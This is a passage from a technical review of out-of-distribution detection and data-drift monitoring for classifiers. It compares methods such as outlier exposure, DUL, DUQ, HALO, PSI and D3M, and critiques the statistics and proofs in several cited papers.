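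The gain of 0.9 points over softmax on ImageNet-OOD is small compared with this variation. The collapse on sketches is much harder to explain as chance, because all nine detectors lost at least 26 points on average over 13 networks. Szyc and colleagues didn't measure the effect of the seed on networks trained on ImageNet, and the effect isn't always so large even on small images. When Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10 three times, the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC on a group of OOD sets that included house numbers had a standard deviation of 0.14 points. Three runs might be too few to include an occasional bad seed, and the nearest-neighbour distance may be steadier in a network with fewer features.

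Engineers who retrain a deployed classifier need to test the detector again, even when the data and training procedure are unchanged. The old threshold may no longer give the intended false-alarm rate.

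## Experiments on training a model to be more sensitive

Engineers can also make a detector more sensitive by changing how they train the classifier. Outlier exposure, for example, trains a network to be uncertain about auxiliary images. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *The Best of Both Worlds* that such training can greatly improve the detection of new classes but make the classifier worse at labelling noisy images of familiar ones. They call this the sensitive-robust dilemma.

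### Better detection, worse labels

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, using a shrunken copy of ImageNet as the auxiliary images. They measured how well the networks detected new images from six collections (house numbers, textures and four sets of scenes) and how well they labelled CIFAR-10 test images with added Gaussian noise. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Training method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, noisy images | FPR95, new classes |
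|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, softmax score | 96.11% | 87.35% | 41.96% |
| Entropy regularisation | 96.04% | 72.57% | 6.63% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 96.10% | 79.03% | 3.61% |
| POEM | 94.32% | 78.89% | 3.32% |
| Prior network | 95.69% | 85.52% | 4.28% |
| SCONE | 95.96% | 78.80% | 7.02% |
| Decoupled uncertainty learning | 96.02% | 88.01% | 5.89% |

Entropy regularisation is another name for outlier exposure. POEM concentrates on the auxiliary images that are hardest to tell from familiar ones. A prior network predicts a distribution over class probabilities. Decoupled uncertainty learning is Zhang and colleagues' own method.

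Entropy regularisation barely changed accuracy on clean images, but it more than doubled the error rate on noisy images, from 12.7% to 27.4%. An engineer who tested only clean images would miss this increase. It is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard deviation between runs was 0.6 points for ordinary training and 3.9 for entropy regularisation.

Across 15 standard corruptions, entropy regularisation raised the average error rate from 23.6% to 32.4%, but the damage depended on the kind of corruption. Errors rose from 42% to 82% on images blurred as if through frosted glass, and from 14% to 22% on images with snow. They rose by less than two percentage points on images with fog and fell slightly on images with altered contrast. The prior network lost much less accuracy than the others, though its accuracy under noise dropped to 79.2% with a different auxiliary collection, TIN-597.

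The results are harder to interpret because some of the auxiliary images weren't unfamiliar. ImageNet has more than a hundred classes of dog, and "dog" is one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Training a network to be uncertain about pictures of dogs could hurt its accuracy on low-quality ones, even if training it to be uncertain about new classes would not. With TIN-597 as the auxiliary collection, entropy regularisation still lowered accuracy under noise, but only to 80.5%.

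SCONE, a 2023 method by Bai and others, uses unlabelled "wild" images to balance detection against accuracy under shift. Zhang and colleagues ran it without any shifted images of familiar classes, to match the conditions for the other methods. Its 78.8% is therefore not a fair measure of how well it works with the data it was designed for.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Entropy regularisation adds about 15 wrong labels per 100 noisy images and lets through about 35 fewer new-class images per 100. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the training is worthwhile when there are more than about 42 new-class images for every 100 noisy ones, a ratio that would be very unusual on a road.

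That calculation may overstate the harm, because accuracy counts every label, including those a monitor would reject. Energy fine-tuning raised the average entropy of predictions on shifted images from 0.11 to 1.05 (the maximum for ten classes is 2.30). If the detector flags many of these less confident predictions, some of the extra errors will trigger a fallback instead of a silent failure. The system would then stop more often in bad conditions, which would make its behaviour less stable.

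### The sensitive-robust theorem

The theorem concerns two kinds of unusual input: noisy images of known classes, with distribution $P_{cov}$, and images of new classes, with distribution $P_{sem}$. Let $L_{cov}$ be the classifier's average cross-entropy loss on the noisy images. Let $L_{det}$ be the outlier-exposure loss on a new-class image, $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \log p_i$, which reaches its minimum of $\log K$ when all $K$ classes have equal probability. Then

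$$L_{cov} \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{sem}\!\left[\sqrt{L_{det}-\log K}\right] - 2\,d(P_{cov},P_{sem}),$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on how engineers train the network.

The last term, $d$, compares how much the predicted probabilities of two networks of the same design differ on noisy images and on new-class images. It is the largest amount, over all such pairs of networks, by which the difference on noisy images can exceed the difference on new-class images, and it lies between 0 and 1. If $d$ is small, two networks with the same predictions on new-class images must also have similar predictions on noisy ones.

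The proof has three steps:

1. A low detection loss means that the predictions on new classes are close to uniform.
2. If $d$ is small, the predictions on noisy images must be close to uniform too.
3. The correct answer for a noisy image puts all the probability on one class, so a nearly uniform prediction has a high loss.

Training the car's network to have low confidence on frames with bicycles could therefore also lower its confidence on frames with pedestrians in snow, if it cannot reliably tell the two kinds of frame apart.

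The theorem applies to detectors that use the softmax score. Zhang and colleagues make a less formal version of the argument for the energy score. Training that raises an outlier's energy pushes each logit down in proportion to its softmax probability, so the largest logit falls fastest and the prediction flattens. The rise in entropy from 0.11 to 1.05 supports this. But with TIN-597, entropy rose only to 0.14 and accuracy under noise still fell from 87.4% to 83.7%, so flatter predictions can't fully explain the loss of accuracy.

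### When the bound is empty

A cross-entropy loss cannot be negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing when the right-hand side is zero or less. We can use the proof to work out when this happens. If every image has one correct label and some network of the chosen design can give all classes equal probability on every input, then $C = 1 - 2/K$, or 0.8 for ten classes.

Even when $d$ is zero, the most favourable case for the theorem, the bound is vacuous until the detection loss on new-class images comes within 0.32 of its minimum. For a network that assigns the same top probability on every such image and spreads the rest evenly, this happens only when that probability falls below about 0.47. If the network is perfectly uncertain about new classes, the bound is still vacuous once $d$ reaches 0.4.

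A flexible network could easily exceed that value. If it can distinguish noisy familiar images from new-class ones, two versions of it can agree on all the new-class images and disagree on the noisy ones, which puts $d$ close to 1. Zhang and colleagues argue that $d$ should be limited in practice, because new-class images are so diverse that some closely resemble familiar ones. They support this with pictures of lookalikes but don't estimate $d$. Their new-class images of house numbers and textures also seem easy to distinguish from noisy photographs of familiar classes such as horses.

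Another gap is that the theorem bounds the loss, not the accuracy. A ten-class classifier that always gives the correct class a probability of 0.19 and every other class 0.09 has a loss of 1.66 but labels every input correctly. The theorem therefore describes a plausible mechanism for a fall in accuracy, but the evidence that accuracy falls, and by how much, comes from the experiments.

### Stronger training and larger images

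If the mechanism is right, giving the auxiliary images more weight in training should improve detection and increase errors under noise. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the extra loss term and found both effects.

| Entropy weight | Error, noisy images | FPR95 | Energy weight | Error, noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.55% | 35.15% | 0 | 9.55% | 20.57% |
| 0.0005 | 13.58% | 8.36% | 0.0001 | 9.46% | 14.69% |
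| 0.005 | 15.48% | 6.37% | 0.001 | 10.32% | 13.54% |
| 0.05 | 17.97% | 5.71% | 0.01 | 16.43% | 8.15% |
| 0.5 | 18.53% | 5.60% | 0.1 | 24.38% | 6.11% |

The figures in this sweep don't match the main results, even though the paper describes the settings as the same. The baseline error is 9.55% in the sweep and 12.65% in the main results, and entropy regularisation at a weight of 0.5 gives 18.5% and 27.4% respectively. Comparisons within the sweep are safer than comparisons between the two sets of results.

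Within the sweep, a small training weight gives most of the improvement in detection. An entropy weight of 0.0005 achieves about 90% of the total reduction in FPR95 with 45% of the total increase in errors. With energy, a weight of 0.001 reduces FPR95 by seven points and adds less than one point of error. Most of the added error comes with the last few points of improvement in detection, and published methods compete over those same points.

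Post-hoc scores cost no accuracy at all, because they leave the classifier unchanged. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, replacing softmax with energy or the Mahalanobis distance lowered FPR95 from 42% to about 32.5%. The dilemma therefore doesn't apply to sensitivity in general. It applies to sensitivity that comes from retraining the network to be less certain. (Ready-made scores can still raise false alarms on harmless changes, as the experiments with sketches and zoomed photographs showed.)

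The loss of accuracy also nearly disappeared on larger photographs. Zhang and colleagues took 200 ImageNet classes as familiar and used the other 800 as auxiliary data. Accuracy under noise was 74.8% with ordinary training, 74.7% with entropy regularisation and 73.3% with energy fine-tuning. But detection hardly improved. Entropy regularisation had an FPR95 of 53.6%, compared with 51.6% for a ready-made score, the largest logit, on the ordinary network. This result is consistent with the theorem, because a network that gains little sensitivity need not lose much accuracy, but it means that the evidence for a large loss of accuracy comes from small images.

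### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

Decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL) is meant to flag unfamiliar inputs without changing the classifier's answers. The network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. For the car's three classes, the parameters (90, 5, 5) and (18, 1, 1) both give average probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, so the label and its confidence are the same. The second distribution is more spread out because its parameters add up to 20 instead of 100. DUL uses this spread, called distributional uncertainty, as the detector's score.

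The method starts from a trained classifier and fine-tunes it by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\lambda \max(0,\, h_0 + m - h) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)\right].$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. For each auxiliary image $x'$, $h$ is the distributional uncertainty, $p$ is the predicted class probabilities, and $h_0$ and $p_0$ are their values before fine-tuning. The second term pushes $h$ above $h_0$ by at least a margin $m$, and the third keeps $p$ close to $p_0$.

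On CIFAR-10, DUL kept the baseline's accuracy under noise and reduced FPR95 to 5.9%. Its accuracy was 0.7 points higher than the baseline's, but this difference is about the size of the variation between runs. POEM and energy fine-tuning detected more new-class images, so DUL gives up a little sensitivity.

Zhang and colleagues also added DUL's third term to two older methods, and the results are good evidence for the proposed mechanism. With energy fine-tuning, accuracy under noise recovered from 79.0% to 87.5%, and FPR95 rose only from 3.6% to 6.2%. With entropy regularisation, accuracy recovered just as well, from 72.6% to 87.4%, but FPR95 rose from 6.6% to 29.6%. Energy can change while the class probabilities stay the same, but the softmax score is computed from those probabilities, so a detector that uses it loses most of its improvement when the network keeps its old probabilities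 on unfamiliar images.

DUL helps a network classify noisy images correctly, but it probably doesn't prevent false alarms on them. As the variance of the added noise increased from 0 to 10, the average distributional uncertainty of a DUL network rose from −21.2 to −14.6. Without DUL, it rose slightly more, from −21.3 to −12.9. The detection tests compared new classes with clean images only, so they don't measure how many noisy images the detector would flag. If an operator sets the threshold using clean images, a self-driving car could recognise a pedestrian in snow but still brake because the detector flags the image as unfamiliar.

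An earlier method, from *Supervision Adaptation Balancing In-distribution Generalization and Out-of-distribution Detection*, addresses a different side effect of auxiliary images. Zhao, Cao and Lin (2022) argue that fixed labels for outliers interfere with learning the real classes. If engineers put all outliers into one extra class, the network may also put familiar images there when they lie between different kinds of outlier. If engineers instead label each outlier as equally likely to belong to every real class, they distort the overall mix of labels and interfere with training the network on its main task.

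Supervision adaptation derives the training signal for outliers from the data. The signal is a set of negative probabilities, one for each class, which in effect push an outlier away from all the classes. The method estimates them by learning to separate outliers from each class in turn. Zhao and colleagues report better classification and better detection across four network designs and eleven OOD datasets. However, they aim for accuracy on ordinary test images, which entropy regularisation barely affected in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Better accuracy on those images doesn't show that a network will stay accurate under noise.

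### Preserving distances between inputs

Distance-preserving networks need no auxiliary images. They are meant to prevent feature collapse, in which a bicycle and a pedestrian end up with nearly the same features, by limiting how far the features can shrink or stretch the distance between two inputs:

$$a\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert \;\le\; b\,\lVert x-x'\rVert, \qquad 0 < a \le b.$$

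The upper limit makes the score stable, because recompressing a frame can move its features only slightly. The lower limit makes it sensitive, because an input far from all the training images can't have the same features as one of them.

No ordinary image classifier can satisfy the lower limit for every pair of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and a continuous function that reduces them to 2,048 features must map some different images to the same point. The distance between two images' pixel values is also a poor guide to how much their meaning differs. Moving the whole picture sideways by a few pixels can change more pixels than adding a distant bicycle, so a network that preserves pixel distances would also respond to harmless changes.

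DUQ, from van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, encourages both limits without guaranteeing either. It learns a central point for each class, assigns an input to the nearest one and uses the distance to that point as the score. For each class $c$, a similarity $K_c$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the input's features move away from the centre. During training, DUQ adds the penalty

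$$\lambda\left[\,\Big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x) \Big\rVert^2 - 1\right]^2,$$

which discourages the total similarity from changing either too quickly or too slowly as the input changes. A one-sided penalty, which only punishes rapid change, failed on a simple two-dimensional problem and left the network confident in regions far from its training data.

van Amersfoort and colleagues call their own explanation speculative. The penalty controls change in only one direction around each input, so in principle the features could still collapse in all the others.

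They also give an example of why sensitivity can conflict with classification. An input has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each following N(0,1), and the label is the sign of $x_1$ except for occasional random flips. The best classifier ignores $x_2$, so it treats the input (1, 1000) the same as (1, 0). A monitor should flag that value of $x_2$ if it is a medical measurement but ignore it if it is the temperature on a distant planet, even though the training data look the same in both cases.

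A detector that responds to every feature is also worse at catching the shifts that matter. Suppose a detector flags inputs that lie far from the centre and has a 5% false-alarm rate. It catches a shift of five standard deviations in the one relevant feature 99.9% of the time if it uses only that feature, but only about half the time if it gives equal weight to 100 irrelevant features as well, because their ordinary variation hides the shift.

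On CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the new images, the penalty raised DUQ's AUROC from 86.1% to 92.7% and lowered its accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. Much of that gain in AUROC only brought DUQ level with an ordinary softmax network of the same design, which had an AUROC of 90.6% and an accuracy of 94.1%. Ensembles avoided the trade-off, since five softmax networks together had an AUROC of 93.3% and an ensemble of several networks reached 95.2% accuracy. However, DUQ runs about four times faster than five networks.

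A stronger penalty didn't always improve detection. In a test with clothing pictures as the familiar data and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar data, AUROC rose from 94.8% without the penalty to 95.5% at a weight of 0.05, then fell to 93.4% at a weight of 1. For CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the weight by how well the score separated right from wrong predictions on familiar images, so they didn't need unfamiliar images to choose it.

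### Training for stability under attack

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) trains a network to resist small perturbations aimed at its detector, whether they make it flag a familiar image or miss an unfamiliar one. The method builds on outlier exposure. For each familiar or auxiliary image, training searches for the small perturbation that changes the network's predicted probabilities most, then penalises that change. Another loss term, based on larger perturbations, stops the network from becoming stable over too wide a range, which would reduce accuracy on clean images.

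Training against only one kind of attack isn't enough. In a two-dimensional example, a network trained on perturbed familiar points resisted false alarms but still let perturbed outliers through. A network trained on perturbed outliers caught them but raised false alarms on perturbed familiar points. Only a network trained on both kinds of points resisted both attacks.

In the main experiments, CIFAR-10 was the familiar data and the attacker could change each colour value by about 3% of its range. The table gives AUROCs.

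| New images | Attack | Outlier exposure | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | None | 90.6% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | On familiar images | 0.4% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | On new images | 0.2% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | On both | 0.0% | 48.9% |
| House numbers | None | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| House numbers | On familiar images | 4.2% | 80.9% |
| House numbers | On new images | 0.0% | 82.3% |
| House numbers | On both | 0.0% | 61.9% |

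On clean images from these two collections, plain outlier exposure has an AUROC five to seven points higher than HALO's. Under attack, however, it rates nearly every perturbed familiar image as more abnormal than a new one, a reversal that HALO avoids.

HALO's other drawbacks depend on the weights in its loss. A higher weight on the auxiliary images improved detection but slightly reduced classification accuracy. Doubling the default weight on stability improved detection when the attacker perturbed both kinds of image, but worsened it when the attacker perturbed only one. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that engineers can tune HALO towards the attack that concerns them most. The benefit looks small, since under attacks meant to cause false alarms, settings chosen to resist those attacks beat settings chosen to resist missed outliers by only 0.4 points on average.

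These attacks assume that the attacker knows the network's weights. Most intruders would not know them, and accidental changes such as dirt on a lens are not computed from them. When the researchers perturbed only the familiar or only the unfamiliar images, HALO's AUROC on CIFAR-100 was about 78% with perturbations computed for a different detector, compared with 66% to 68% with perturbations computed for HALO itself. Scale is the harder problem, because with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, no method they tested had an AUROC above 50% when the attacker perturbed both kinds of image. The larger number of classes didn't fully explain the decline.

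## Simulated monitoring of data streams

A drift monitor, unlike the image detectors in the last two sections, may test each of many features separately every day, so even a small false-alarm rate per test can produce frequent false alarms. Simulations are convenient for measuring this because the researcher controls whether and when the data change.

### Thirty days without drift

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five drift tests on census records of about 30,000 people, with 14 features such as age, education and working hours. On each of 30 simulated days, the monitor compared a random batch of records with a fixed reference set. The batches came from the reference distribution, so every alarm was false. Singh tried batch sizes from 50 to 500 and repeated each run with five random seeds.

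The population stability index (PSI) used ten bins per feature and a threshold of 0.2. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and LSDD used a nominal significance level of 5%. LSDD estimates the squared difference between two probability densities. The domain classifier raised an alarm when its AUROC reached 0.6. The table gives the average number of days, out of 30, with a false alarm.

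| Test | 50 records a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Domain classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Singh then injected drift by gradually raising people's ages by a total of 5 to 20 years over ten days, with 200 records a day. The next table gives the share of those ten days on which each test raised an alarm. These rates include the first days, when ages had hardly changed.

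| Test | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years | Days to first alarm, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 30% | 68% | 86% | 90% | 2.0 |
| PSI | 40% | 66% | 74% | 84% | 2.6 |
| LSDD | 8% | 48% | 64% | 74% | 3.6 |
| Domain classifier | 0% | 0% | 28% | 46% | 6.4 |
| MMD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | None |

At this batch size, KS detected the larger shifts more often than PSI and raised an eighth as many false alarms. PSI had the higher detection rate only for the smallest shift.

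MMD never detected anything, which Singh attributes to its default kernel. The scale of the features may also matter. One column of the census data is a statistical weight that runs into the hundreds of thousands, and Singh lists no rescaling step. If the columns kept their original units, adding 20 years to someone's age would barely change their distance from anyone else. (LSDD also uses a Gaussian kernel and did detect the shift, so this explanation works only if its software rescales the data.)

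### Sampling noise in PSI

PSI's false alarms at 50 records a day are what sampling noise predicts. If nothing has changed and the reference shares are known exactly, the batch size $n$ times PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $B-1$ degrees of freedom, where $B$ is the number of bins:

$$n \times \mathrm{PSI} \sim \chi^2_{B-1}.$$

With ten bins and 50 records, PSI therefore averages 0.18 without any drift, just below Singh's threshold of 0.2. The chance that one feature's PSI exceeds this threshold is the chance that a chi-squared variable with nine degrees of freedom exceeds $0.2n$. If the 14 features are independent and an alarm on any of them counts, the formula gives the following predictions.

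| Records a day | False-alarm chance, one feature | Predicted alarm days out of 30 | Singh's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 29.9 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 1.8% | 6.7 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 0.04% | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.0008% | 0.003 | 1.6 |

The prediction matches at 50 records but is far too low at 100 or more. Part of the gap comes from the approximation, which is poor in small samples. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) simulated PSI a million times with ten equal bins and no shift. With 100 records, PSI exceeded 0.25 in 0.86% of simulations, almost three times the 0.30% the formula gives. But tripling the 1.8% in the table would still give only about 16 alarm days at 100 records, not 29.

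A small reference set would add its own noise. If it were no larger than the daily batch, the formula would predict 29.9 alarm days at 100 records, 22 at 150 and 7 at 200. The last two figures are higher than Singh's results, and Singh describes the reference as the full training distribution.

The bins are a more likely cause. Singh specifies ten equal-frequency bins, but a feature such as sex, with two values in these data, can't be divided that way. Country of origin has about 40 values, most of them rare. If the software gave each value its own bin, the average PSI for that feature, according to the formula, would be about 0.4 with 100 records, twice the threshold. Most of those bins would also be empty on any given day, so PSI would depend on the small number the software substitutes for zero. If a bin holds 4% of the reference data and none of the batch, and the software replaces the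 zero with 0.01%, that bin alone adds 0.24 to PSI, enough for an alarm. Singh doesn't report the alarms by feature or explain how the code treats empty bins, so this explanation is a guess.

Singh recommends PSI only for batches of more than about 200 records. That number depends on the bins, the threshold and the number of features, so it won't carry over to other systems. It is better to vary the threshold with the batch size. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes how to find the threshold by simulating many batches from the reference shares, computing PSI for each and taking a high percentile. For ten equal bins and 14 features, the chi-squared formula gives a threshold of about $24.5/n$ for a batch of $n$ records at a 5% daily false-alarm rate, which is 0.49 for 50 records and 0.12 for 200.

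Fixed thresholds also make PSI less sensitive in larger batches. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a moderate shift, with a true PSI of 0.1. The measured value exceeded 0.25, the usual trigger for rebuilding a credit model, in 55% of batches of 50 records and 0.03% of batches of 500. In the small batches, it exceeded 0.25 mostly because noise inflated the measurement.

With large samples, ordinary significance tests can flag changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among a bank's clients rises from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 clients, the KS test gives a p-value of 0.15% and so rejects stability, though few lenders would care about the change. Potgieter and colleagues propose instead testing the hypothesis that no category's share has moved by more than a tolerance the user chooses, such as five percentage points. The rejection threshold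 then depends on both the sample size and the tolerance.

### Many features, many days

A monitor that tests 14 independent features each day at the 5% level has a 51% daily chance of at least one false alarm. A Bonferroni correction for the 14 features reduces the daily chance to about 5%, but the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is still 78%. To hold the 30-day chance to 5%, the operator has to correct for all 420 tests.

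The drawback depends on the shift. Suppose the mean of one feature moves by 0.2 standard deviations, and the monitor runs a simple test of the mean on 200 records a day.

| Correction | Level per test | False-alarm days out of 30 | Daily chance of detecting the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 15.4 | 81% |
| For 14 features | 0.36% | 1.5 | 47% |
| For 14 features and 30 days | 0.012% | 0.05 | 15% |

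If the shift lasts, the main drawback is delayed detection. Over ten days, even the strictest version has an 81% chance of raising at least one alarm. Combining the ten days of data with CUSUM would work better than running ten separate tests.

Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms but also reduces sensitivity, and claims to have measured this trade-off. The published tables support neither conclusion. For KS, MMD and LSDD, the corrected and uncorrected false-alarm figures are identical at all ten batch sizes. Singh writes in one chart caption that the correction substantially reduced false alarms for all three tests at 200 records, but MMD had none at that size even without the correction. The detection rates cover only the standard thresholds, so they can't be compared with rates under the correction.

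The stated threshold is also wrong. Singh gives it as 0.05 divided by 14 features, or about 0.007, but the correct result is 0.0036. Dividing by seven would give 0.007. MMD and LSDD don't need the threshold divided by the number of features, because each runs a single test on all the features together.

The uncorrected rows look as if they came from a stricter threshold than 5%. Across the ten batch sizes and five seeds, Singh simulated 1,500 days without drift. A single 5% test each day should raise about 75 false alarms. MMD raised 9 and LSDD 17. KS raised 11, although 14 uncorrected KS tests a day should produce hundreds. The software may explain the KS figure. Singh lists the library alibi-detect among the tools, and according to its documentation (Seldon's *alibi_detect.cd.ks*), the KS detector applies the Bonferroni correction by default. The only alternative Seldon lists is another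 correction. This wouldn't explain the MMD and LSDD figures.

The paper is a single-author preprint on one data set, and nobody seems to have replicated it. Its finding that PSI is unreliable in small batches agrees with the theory and with Potgieter and colleagues' simulations. The low false-alarm counts for the other tests are less certain, because those tests may not have run at the stated significance level.

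### Disagreement as a sign of harm

All five of Singh's tests check for any change in the inputs, harmful or not, so correcting their thresholds removes only the alarms caused by chance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a monitor, D3M, that is also meant to avoid raising alarms for real changes that don't lower the model's accuracy.

D3M compares the deployed model with other models that fit the training data about equally well. Suppose several versions of the car's classifier all do well on daytime frames. If they also agree at dusk, the daytime data were probably enough to determine the right answers there. If they disagree in fog, at least some of them must be wrong, possibly including the deployed one. The monitor can measure this disagreement without labels.

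The method has three stages:

1. **Train.** The last layer of the network produces a normal distribution over the logits instead of a single set of logits. The deployed model's label $\bar{y}_i$ for input $i$ is the most probable class after averaging over this distribution.
2. **Calibrate.** The monitor draws $m$ unlabelled inputs from held-out in-distribution data. It then samples $K = 5{,}000$ alternative sets of labels, $\hat{y}^{(k)}$, and records the largest share that differs from the deployed model's labels. It repeats this 1,000 times to learn how much disagreement is normal.
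3. **Deploy.** The monitor collects $m$ new inputs, computes the same quantity and raises an alarm if it is above, for example, the 90th percentile of the stored values.

The quantity it computes is

$$\phi = \max_{k \le K} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}^{(k)}_i \neq \bar{y}_i\}.$$

Earlier disagreement methods, such as Detectron, fine-tune new models on the training data each time they test a batch. D3M only samples from the last layer, so a hospital doesn't have to keep its training records on the monitoring machine. However, D3M picks each alternative label at random according to the class probabilities, so if the model gives its own label a probability of 0.8, the alternative label differs about 20% of the time. In practice, $\phi$ largely tracks the model's average uncertainty over the batch. A shift that makes the model confidently wrong could therefore go undetected.

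The experiments tested detection on three shifts known to lower accuracy, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%. The heart-disease model was trained on data from patients in Cleveland and Hungary and then tested on data from patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. A CIFAR-10 classifier was tested on newly collected photographs of the same ten classes, and a cancer classifier on tissue slides from a hospital not included in its training data.

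| Inputs per batch | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| Photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Tissue slides | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Small batches gave erratic results. For heart disease with 50 patients, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across training runs. Detectron usually did better at this size, with detection rates of 82%, 83% and 96% on the three data sets. A domain classifier detected the heart-disease shift 98% of the time with 50 patients but detected the new photographs only 4% of the time.

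These rates are probably optimistic for two reasons. The researchers chose D3M's settings partly by how well those settings detected the harmful shifts, which an operator can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet. They also counted only training runs whose false-alarm rate on fresh in-distribution data was below 10%, and repeated training until ten runs passed. An operator could make the same check before deployment, but the researchers don't report how many runs failed it.

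The test of harmless shifts used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The researchers trained a model on older records to predict death within 14 days, then ran it on successive half-years from 2018 to 2021, during which its performance hardly changed. They report that D3M kept a low false-alarm rate while other methods raised more alarms, but they give the rates only in a chart. The chart uses a 5% target, although the text sets 10% for all experiments. D3M's low rate is encouraging because the other methods' alarms suggest that the inputs did change, but the test covers only one slow shift in one data set. When the researchers instead trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included patients over 85, performance fell and every method detected the change.

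### What the disagreement proofs cover

The paper also proves that an idealised version of D3M has a false-alarm rate close to the chosen level under any non-deteriorating shift. However, a shift counts as deteriorating in the proof if some model that fits the training data disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new inputs than on the old ones, even if the deployed model is right whenever they disagree.

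The link between disagreement and accuracy is sound in one direction. If the rule that determines the correct labels hasn't changed and the model's error rate rises, then that rule disagrees with the model more often than before. The lemma for the other direction, that rising disagreement implies rising error, requires disagreement to rise by at least $2(\kappa + \epsilon)$. Here $\epsilon$ is an error rate on familiar data and $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any set of inputs. But the inputs on which two models disagree are such a set, so disagreement can rise by at most $\kappa$, and the condition can never hold when there is any shift. The proofs therefore don't show that D3M ignores every shift that leaves accuracy intact. The evidence for this is the hospital experiment.

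The paper also describes how the monitor can miss harmful shifts. This happens when the alternative models disagree with the deployed one at least as much on familiar data as they can on new data. The monitor then detects harmful shifts hardly more often than it raises false alarms, no matter how many inputs it collects. Training a more accurate model makes this less likely, because fewer alternatives can then match its accuracy while disagreeing with it.

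### Counterfactual model testing

A D3M alarm doesn't identify what changed or estimate how much accuracy has fallen. Leest and colleagues try to do both by recreating the observed changes on older data with known labels. Their running example is a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening drops because people are listening less, more of them will probably leave. But the drop could also come from a fault in the data pipeline that fills missing counts with zeros, in which case the subscribers haven't changed but the model receives wrong inputs.

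Methods that assume a change in the population can do badly when the cause is a recording fault, and vice versa. Importance weighting suits a population change because it gives more weight to labelled reference cases that resemble current ones. Optimal transport suits a recording fault because it matches current inputs to reference inputs and carries over their labels. The table gives the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate and runs from 0 to 1.

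| Simulated change | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Pipeline fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes happened together, both methods did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

Leest and colleagues' method first uses the pipeline's own logs to find faults, such as a failed link between two tables or an out-of-date copy of the listening data. It reproduces each fault on the reference data. For example, if ages are missing for 60% of current subscribers, it deletes ages at that rate and fills the gaps as the live pipeline does. Next, it reweights the reference subscribers using only features that the faults don't affect. If $A$ stands for those features, a subscriber with $A=a$ gets the weight

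$$w(a) = \frac{P_{now}(A=a)}{P_{ref}(A=a)}.$$

The operator then runs the model on the altered data and scores its outputs against the known labels. The operator can estimate how much performance repairing a fault would recover by undoing that fault and running the test again.

In experiments on 15 data sets with simulated faults, the combined method usually gave the best estimates. With missing data in the subscriber example, the average error in estimated accuracy was 13.5 percentage points when assuming no change, 4.9 with importance weighting and 3.0 with the combined method. However, assuming no change was slightly more accurate for F1 on a set of loans with missing data. Including the population change improved estimates of a repair's value for every combination of data, fault and performance measure.

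Operators can also use the method to decide which alarms to ignore. In a simulated 12-week deployment, the link to subscribers' profiles failed for a large share of people in week 6, but repairing it would have gained very little; a changed payment code mattered more. By week 12, the copy of the listening data was badly out of date, yet restoring it would have lowered F1, because the detection rate would have fallen by more than precision rose. Engineers who relied on a drift test that ranked these faults by the size of the change in the data could easily fix the wrong one.

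### Injected and real drift

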